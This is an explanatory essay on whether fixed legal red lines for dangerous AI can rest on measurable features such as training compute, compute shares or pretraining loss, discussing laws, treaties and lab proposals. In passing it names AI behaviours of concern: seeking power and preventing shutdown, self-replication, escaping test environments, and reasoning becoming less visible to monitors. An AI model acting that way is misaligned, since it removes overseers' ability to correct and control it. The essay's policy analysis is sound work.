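# Can Fixed Red Lines Be Set for Dangerous AI? Measurable Risk Features and How They Combine

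## What is a red line for AI, and which features might define one?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that nobody may cross, either at all or until a stated condition is met. Many proposed red lines forbid uses, such as leaving a nuclear launch decision to a machine. Others forbid actions an AI system might take on its own, such as copying itself onto other computers. A red line can also apply to the system itself, in which case the law forbids building an AI with certain properties, whatever its intended use. Lawmakers who want to ban a kind of system have to name those properties, and inspectors have to be able to check them.

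In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, an August post on the online forum LessWrong, Karl von Wendt (2022) asked what lawmakers should write in a global law banning the creation of "dangerous AI", meaning AI that could pose an existential threat. The ban would last at least until researchers had solved the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. He considered the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero harmless, and wanted to know where the danger begins between these and an unstoppable superintelligence.

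### Seven candidate features

Von Wendt offered seven risk features, meaning measurable properties that might raise the danger a system poses:

- Breadth: the more domains a system is competent in, the likelier it is to do something unforeseen and unwanted in one of them.
- Complexity: people find a more complex system harder to predict.
- Opacity: the less people can understand of how a system works, the less they can predict it. Neural networks tend to be worse in this respect than older symbolic programs.
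- World model: a system that knows more about the world makes better plans for changing it, including in directions people do not want.
- Strategic awareness: a system that grasps that it is part of its own environment, and that its plans depend on it, gains reasons to seek power, improve itself and prevent its own shutdown.
- Stability: a system that keeps learning and changing is less predictable than one whose makers train it once and leave it alone.
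- Computing power: more of it makes a system more powerful, and faster decisions leave people less time to understand and correct them.

He deliberately left out internet access because he considered it a matter of containment. Four of the listed features, breadth, complexity, opacity and instability, matter because they make a system hard to predict. The other three matter mainly because they let it do more. A system can raise one of these concerns without the other. For example, a large network that forecasts the weather is complex and opaque, but it doesn't represent the people who might switch it off.

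He rejected the most familiar measure, which is whether an AI can solve problems in general as well as a person can. Using that measure can lead people to think that danger is as far off as a full understanding of the human brain. It also misses systems with uneven abilities. For example, an AI with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image. A system that did reach human level in general problem-solving would already far exceed people in memory, speed of thought and access to data. He concluded that the line must lie somewhere below human-level generality.

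The argument depends mainly on the example of the persuader, since one conceivable case is enough to show that an AI can be dangerous without general ability. A commenter on the post also doubted that every AI with general ability is dangerous. An AI that only predicts what a skilled human would do next, and then does it, might match people in most fields without threatening anyone. If both points are right, a law based on "human-level AI" would miss some dangerous systems and cover some harmless ones.

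Von Wendt said he did not know how much each feature on the list matters, how the features interact, or whether any of them has an absolute threshold, a fixed value that could serve as a red line and would not change as time passes and rivals advance. He thought grey areas were more likely than sharp boundaries.

### How developers build and score a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and von Wendt suggested using the parameter count as one measure of complexity. Developers train a network by adjusting these numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for a standard language model is six operations per parameter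 for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Von Wendt's "computing power" is broader because it also covers how fast the finished system runs.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Its average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing a program that works. Evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to test what the resulting model can do. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A lawmaker who uses any of these numbers is using a proxy, an easily measured substitute for danger, which is hard to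 measure.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is the value of a measure at which a duty, safeguard or ban begins to apply. A red line is the strictest response a threshold can trigger, and most existing thresholds trigger something milder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the thresholds in use or under discussion by what they measure.

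Compute thresholds apply to training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and gives their providers extra duties. The model in the calculation above would fall just short. Developers can forecast training compute early and measure it easily, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than experts once thought necessary, so compute thresholds miss small dangerous models while overloading evaluators with large harmless ones. Both publications propose using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

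Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability is more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, and companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other kind. However, the harm also depends on who uses the system and in what setting.

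Risk thresholds are defined directly in terms of harm, by combining its likelihood and severity. A threshold might require that the probability of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries also use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

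Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in theory but unreliable in practice. Aviation regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. A company that must stay under a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone must decide how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of a general-purpose technology, and better estimates would not settle that question of values. They recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, working out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and basing most decisions on those capabilities. This approach is sensible, and capability thresholds are easier to apply, but they still depend on uncertain risk estimates and will be poor if those estimates are poor.

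### Uses, behaviours and systems

Most published red lines do not include any such number. *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, divides them into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. A ban on uses applies to people, and governments mostly enforce it by punishing offenders afterwards. A ban on behaviours applies to the system itself, which must not spy through webcams, for instance, even if spying would help with a legitimate request, and its makers may have to satisfy a regulator before release. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), likewise says that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable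 risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says developers probably cannot do this for many current language models, because nobody can trace how the models reach their outputs.

Von Wendt's features belong to neither group because they describe what a system is. A limit on them would stop a developer from building the system in the first place. Some of the bans that campaigners have published as examples of banned "behaviours" also limit what anyone may build. They include bans on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorisation, and on developing systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control. These bans raise von Wendt's difficulty again, since an inspector would have to recognise such a system before it misbehaved.

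### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Those examples come from CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the best-known campaign on the subject. The two civil-society groups launched it on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. The list later grew to more than 300 and included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, in operation and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They endorsed no particular lines and left the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a clear and verifiable list in July.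 They hoped that by December either a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would start treaty negotiations.

By autumn 2026, some red lines on uses of AI already existed. The EU bans social scoring, among other practices, and the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That autumn, governments called for action on the systems themselves. On 21 September, 22 leaders signed President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" but named no threshold. Three days later, the campaign's organisers complained in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that AI companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They urged governments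 to open negotiations on thresholds at once, starting with recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself).

President Trump, however, told the same General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They promised common evaluation methods and warnings about serious incidents, and the developers also promised mechanisms to shut models down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

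States have not agreed to ban even autonomous weapons, which are among the campaign's examples and which diplomats had discussed for years. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Two days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline. At the start of December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for.

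### Five tests for a candidate

Reluctance explains part of this record, but even a willing government would have to decide what to put in the text. The World Economic Forum paper calls for red lines that are clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same across contexts, places and times. Behaviours meet the second condition more easily than features do, because a feature such as parameter count is not obviously unacceptable in itself. A feature has to be justified by its connection to harm, and five tests help to judge whether it is.

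1. People can measure it. Two inspectors who examine the same system should reach the same answer. Self-replication comes fairly close, because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" does not: a system that gathers more computing resources to finish a harmless task might or might not count.

2. People know its value before harm is done. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, proposed in September 2026 that an AI which "escapes its testing environment" is too powerful, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported. The proposal is clear, but an inspector who waited for the escape would learn of the danger too late. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts.

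3. It tracks danger. Systems above the line should be more dangerous than systems below it, with few harmful ones slipping under and few harmless ones caught.

4. Developers cannot easily game it. A company should have no cheap way to lower the number while leaving the danger where it was.

5. Its meaning lasts. A value that marks a dangerous system today should mark an equally dangerous one in five years, even though better algorithms will by then get more out of the same resources.

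## Can a fixed limit rest on training compute?

Training compute is easier to measure than any other candidate. For a standard language model, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token gives a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The network needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and the training program needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

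6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the hours their chips ran by the speed the chips reached. *EngGPT2* (2026) does this for a much smaller language model to determine its status under EU law. Training took about 250,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. The chips ran at 21% of that speed in pretraining and more slowly in later stages, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

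There is no standard method for measuring training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats this as a minor problem because the compute behind leading models grows about fourfold a year, so the exact method makes little difference. The choice of method would matter more under a ban, where a small error could decide whether a company had broken the law.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and other companies often repeat it many times on the same model. EU lawmakers chose a wider count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when officials drafted the EU's law, but developers now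 rely heavily on artificial data and on later training in reasoning, both of which can use a lot of compute. The wider count therefore suits current models better, because counting only pretraining would miss part of what makes them capable.

### Compute lines in law and in a draft treaty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules became enforceable in August 2026.

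California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold but requires reports within 72 hours. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the compute of the European threshold, but well below the American one. None of these laws limits the size of model a developer may train.

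A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would set fixed limits on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 times the compute the ban would allow. EngGPT2, which cost about €500,000 to train, would have needed approval. To prevent secret training, the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

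Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows which scale of training is dangerous and that a limit set too high could do enormous harm, so they chose a cautious one, 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a little below the compute used to train some strong models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other proposals have used similar numbers. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan under which a single international laboratory would build every model above 10²³ FLOP.

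### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best tool available for identifying models that need attention. Their main reason is a scaling law, an observed pattern in which more training compute goes with lower prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more.

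Training compute also has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before training and calculate it before release. A cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. Evading a limit by cutting compute will usually leave a company with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high limit spares small developers.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. One A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 40,000 of them for three months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that few companies supply advanced chips and that governments can deny chips to particular users. This matters most for an international ban, because rival states would have to check on each other, and they can count chips in a data centre more easily than they can agree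 on whether a model can deceive people.

### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the connection between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that this makes thresholds written into law shortsighted. The connection changes mainly because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the same ability takes less compute each year.

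Suppose an ability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and the amount needed halves every h months. After t months a developer needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

If h is eight months, the compute needed for a given ability halves six times in four years, a 64-fold fall. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The developer would have no duties under the current Californian or European lines, though a system with the same ability would have been over both four years earlier. The proposed bans have already weakened in this way. *Taking control* and the MIRI treaty both set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they appeared about two years apart. If the eight-month figure is right, a run of that size could achieve in late 2025 what would have taken almost nine times as much compute in late 2023.

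The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023. For a while, other estimates agreed with it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three with halving times of six to eight months. Estimates that use newer models show much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least compute needed to reach each level of ability fell over time. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average of the trends was 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and 50-fold.

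These differences grow quickly when projected forward. The table shows what would happen to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | FLOP needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10²² |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | about 3 months | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
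| 60× (MIRI, weighted average) | 2 months | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row can't be a serious forecast, since one A100 chip can perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations in about seven hours. A 60-fold rate may describe two unusual years, but it is hard to believe it could continue for four more. The middle row is more troubling because it is Epoch AI's central guess. At that rate, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall within four years to the level below which the MIRI treaty requires no monitoring.

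The estimates disagree partly because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 240-million-fold in a year. The estimates also differ because some studies cover only pretraining and others include part of the training that follows.

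The table may be too pessimistic about a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many of the measured efficiency gains depend on the scale of training. In its experiments, a modern transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper extrapolates this to more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP. If most progress works like this, developers got more from each operation largely because they were using more operations, and a ban on larger runs would slow the progress that weakens the ban.

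Relying on that would be a mistake. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figures come from extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from better data, and a cap on the size of training runs might not slow that in the same way.

The rate could also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens as AI systems take over more AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute would slow progress, so it can't show whether a cap would prevent the acceleration. If progress did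 accelerate, the halving time would not stay constant.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Developers can also make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's measured ability with 3% of the compute. The usual count excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A law could include it, but then an inspector would have to find out where a developer's training data came from.

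Distillation, in which a small model learns from an existing larger one, is a bigger problem for a threshold in one country than for a worldwide ban. If nobody may train above the threshold, nobody can produce new, more capable models to distill from, although those that already exist would remain available.

Computation at the time of use, known as inference, is harder to deal with. A reasoning model works through a problem in many steps before it answers, and it often answers better if it works for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that multiplying inference by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or about five. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.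 A model with a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's duties could therefore perform like one well above the American threshold.

The rule is rough because extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. When Ord was writing, many methods also stopped improving beyond a certain amount of computation. But Tillman (2026) says in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with more computation per task than they ever used in training, and that this makes it harder to test them for dangerous abilities.

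The extra computation still offers some protection, because a user who needs 10,000 times as much for each task can run only one ten-thousandth as many tasks on the same chips. This would limit a business more than an attacker who needs to solve one problem.

Lawmakers could also count inference compute, but Ord points out that the rule would then regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model could be legal for one customer and illegal for another, depending on how each ran it. Ord suggests a compromise that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models above a lower line, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Since reasoning training is now standard among leading developers, the lower line would probably become the effective threshold.

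### The number of models above the line

Growing budgets push more models above a fixed line, even as better methods let capable models fall below it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and projects that the number added each year will keep rising. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would cross the EU's line within months.

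These two trends give regulators reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to spare local companies. But the fall in the compute needed for a given ability is a reason to lower it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably over the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached leading abilities with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and that measures of capability should supplement it.

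Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold that selects the few most advanced models for closer study should rise as the field advances, while one meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from existing has to fall.

### Can the line be repaired?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that compute should serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model's abilities deciding which safeguards it needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar position emerging in other work, that training compute is useful for preliminary screening but can't support regulation by itself.

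This is a good defence of the existing laws. If a filter selects a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. A red line has no later stage to correct such a mistake, so this defence doesn't apply to a ban. The case for a ban based on compute has to rest on Scher and colleagues' claim that a crude limit that states can verify is better than no limit.

One proposed fix is to count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. In principle, a fixed limit in these units would keep its meaning as methods improve. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better, but they say it is much harder to measure. An inspector would need to know the efficiency gain, but researchers disagree about its size, and it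 differs between companies and perhaps between scales of training. Pretraining loss measures the result of training directly, so an inspector using it wouldn't need to know the gain.

Another fix is to revise the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but sets no timetable. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically, for example by halving it every eight months. This would protect against delay but would be far too slow if Epoch AI's best guess is right. After four years the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training a model with the ability it was meant to prevent would take only 10²² FLOP.

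The MIRI treaty allows for revision and also restricts research into better training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need such a restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months. It suggests that inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly, but warns that this would work much less well once AI systems could do the research. A ban based on a limit on training operations therefore also depends on judging which research to allow.

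### Limiting the compute that goes into improving AI

In November 2026, several researchers proposed limiting that work through compute as well. Their rule would restrict the share of its chips that a company may use to make AI more capable, but would not cap the size of a training run. Unlike a limit on single runs, it would cover the experiments that produce better algorithms.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research and development that improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Companies may be able to publish such totals, since Anthropic's *Measurements for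 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) already gives figures on how the company allocates its compute.

The cap depends on a definition of work that improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for such a definition. Cutting the compute used for the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The cut should still have this effect when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

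Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and people outside the companies can still use the models. Outside use spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They don't think any definition can identify exactly the work that improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and are willing to ignore activities that use little compute.

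That last choice is risky, because a small experiment can lead to an important discovery. It is more reasonable if, as some AI researchers report, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so that companies need large-scale tests to learn which ones are useful.

Safety research causes the most difficulty because it can also improve capabilities. For example, a filter that removes dangerous biology from a model's training text might also remove low-quality writing, making the model better at everything else. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they list data filtering among their central examples. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. In a longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic method would not withstand companies determined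 to cheat, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The forms of cheating that worry them most include using outside chips and mislabelling capabilities work.

A cap on a share of compute is also not a fixed limit. If a company's total compute grows fourfold, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one. To hold the amount of this work constant, a regulator would have to cap the number of operations as well, but better methods would then let each operation achieve more, as they do in a training run.

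## Is pretraining loss a better basis for a limit?

A compute count measures what a developer puts into a model. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training worked.

To calculate the loss, an evaluator goes through a text the model has not seen, one token at a time, and records the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If the text has n tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

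L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^L.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model gave half the correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average probability would still be 0.5, but the loss would rise to 1.20 and the perplexity to 3.3. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The amount varies from text to text, so a loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text the evaluator used.

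In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on pretraining loss is key to understanding advances in AI. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens take fewer bits to store. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and thinks later techniques mostly harness the intelligence this produces.

Loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute count does not. If two companies use the same compute and one has cleaner data or a better network design, its model will usually have a lower loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the size of these improvements by training small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the publicly known methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training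 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times as efficient, although Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models.

However, they made this comparison using scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because their models had learned from different data. A model whose training text resembles the test text gets a lower loss without being more capable in general. Any comparison of loss between companies has the same problem, since each trains on its own mix of data.

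### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

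Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, about the same as in the example where every correct token gets a probability of 0.5. He wrote that he did not know what those abilities would be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss could therefore cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but its exact value would be a guess for the same reason.

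*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He left the value of the first limit to a future industry standard and hoped that further limits would follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later.

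Pachocki had explained why he worried about monitoring in a September essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI relied heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but its tests showed that this was becoming less dependable. One cause was better pretraining, which made models much smarter even when they did not write down any reasoning for a monitor to read. If he is right, a fall in loss is a sign both that a model can do more and that its overseers may see less of how it does it. This makes loss more directly connected to danger than an operation count is.

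### The faster fall since early 2026

Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model.

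Going from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window would take just over three years at the earlier rate, but between five and six months at the later rate.

Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had spare computing power, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw isn't certain of this explanation but treats it as the default, and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The later line covers less than a year of models, so it is too early to tell.

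Toby Ord, who proposed the rule of thumb for inference, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, which would have hidden some of the earlier years' progress and made the later fall look more sudden.

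Ord's other concern is that the test text is code, and because newer models train with more emphasis on code, their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 models with publicly available weights on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three measures correlated strongly, which weakens the concern. It remains for OpenAI's models, which Ivanov could not run, because OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than other developers did.

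A limit set at a particular value of loss could be applied without knowing why the loss fell. The cause mainly affects how long researchers have to develop better monitors before models reach the limit. An artefact would be more serious, because the limit would then be based on a faulty scale.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, companies can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a cap on loss would push them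 to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, summarises these drawbacks.

Kaplan illustrated the first drawback by setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own capability index, as oaoage reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
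| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

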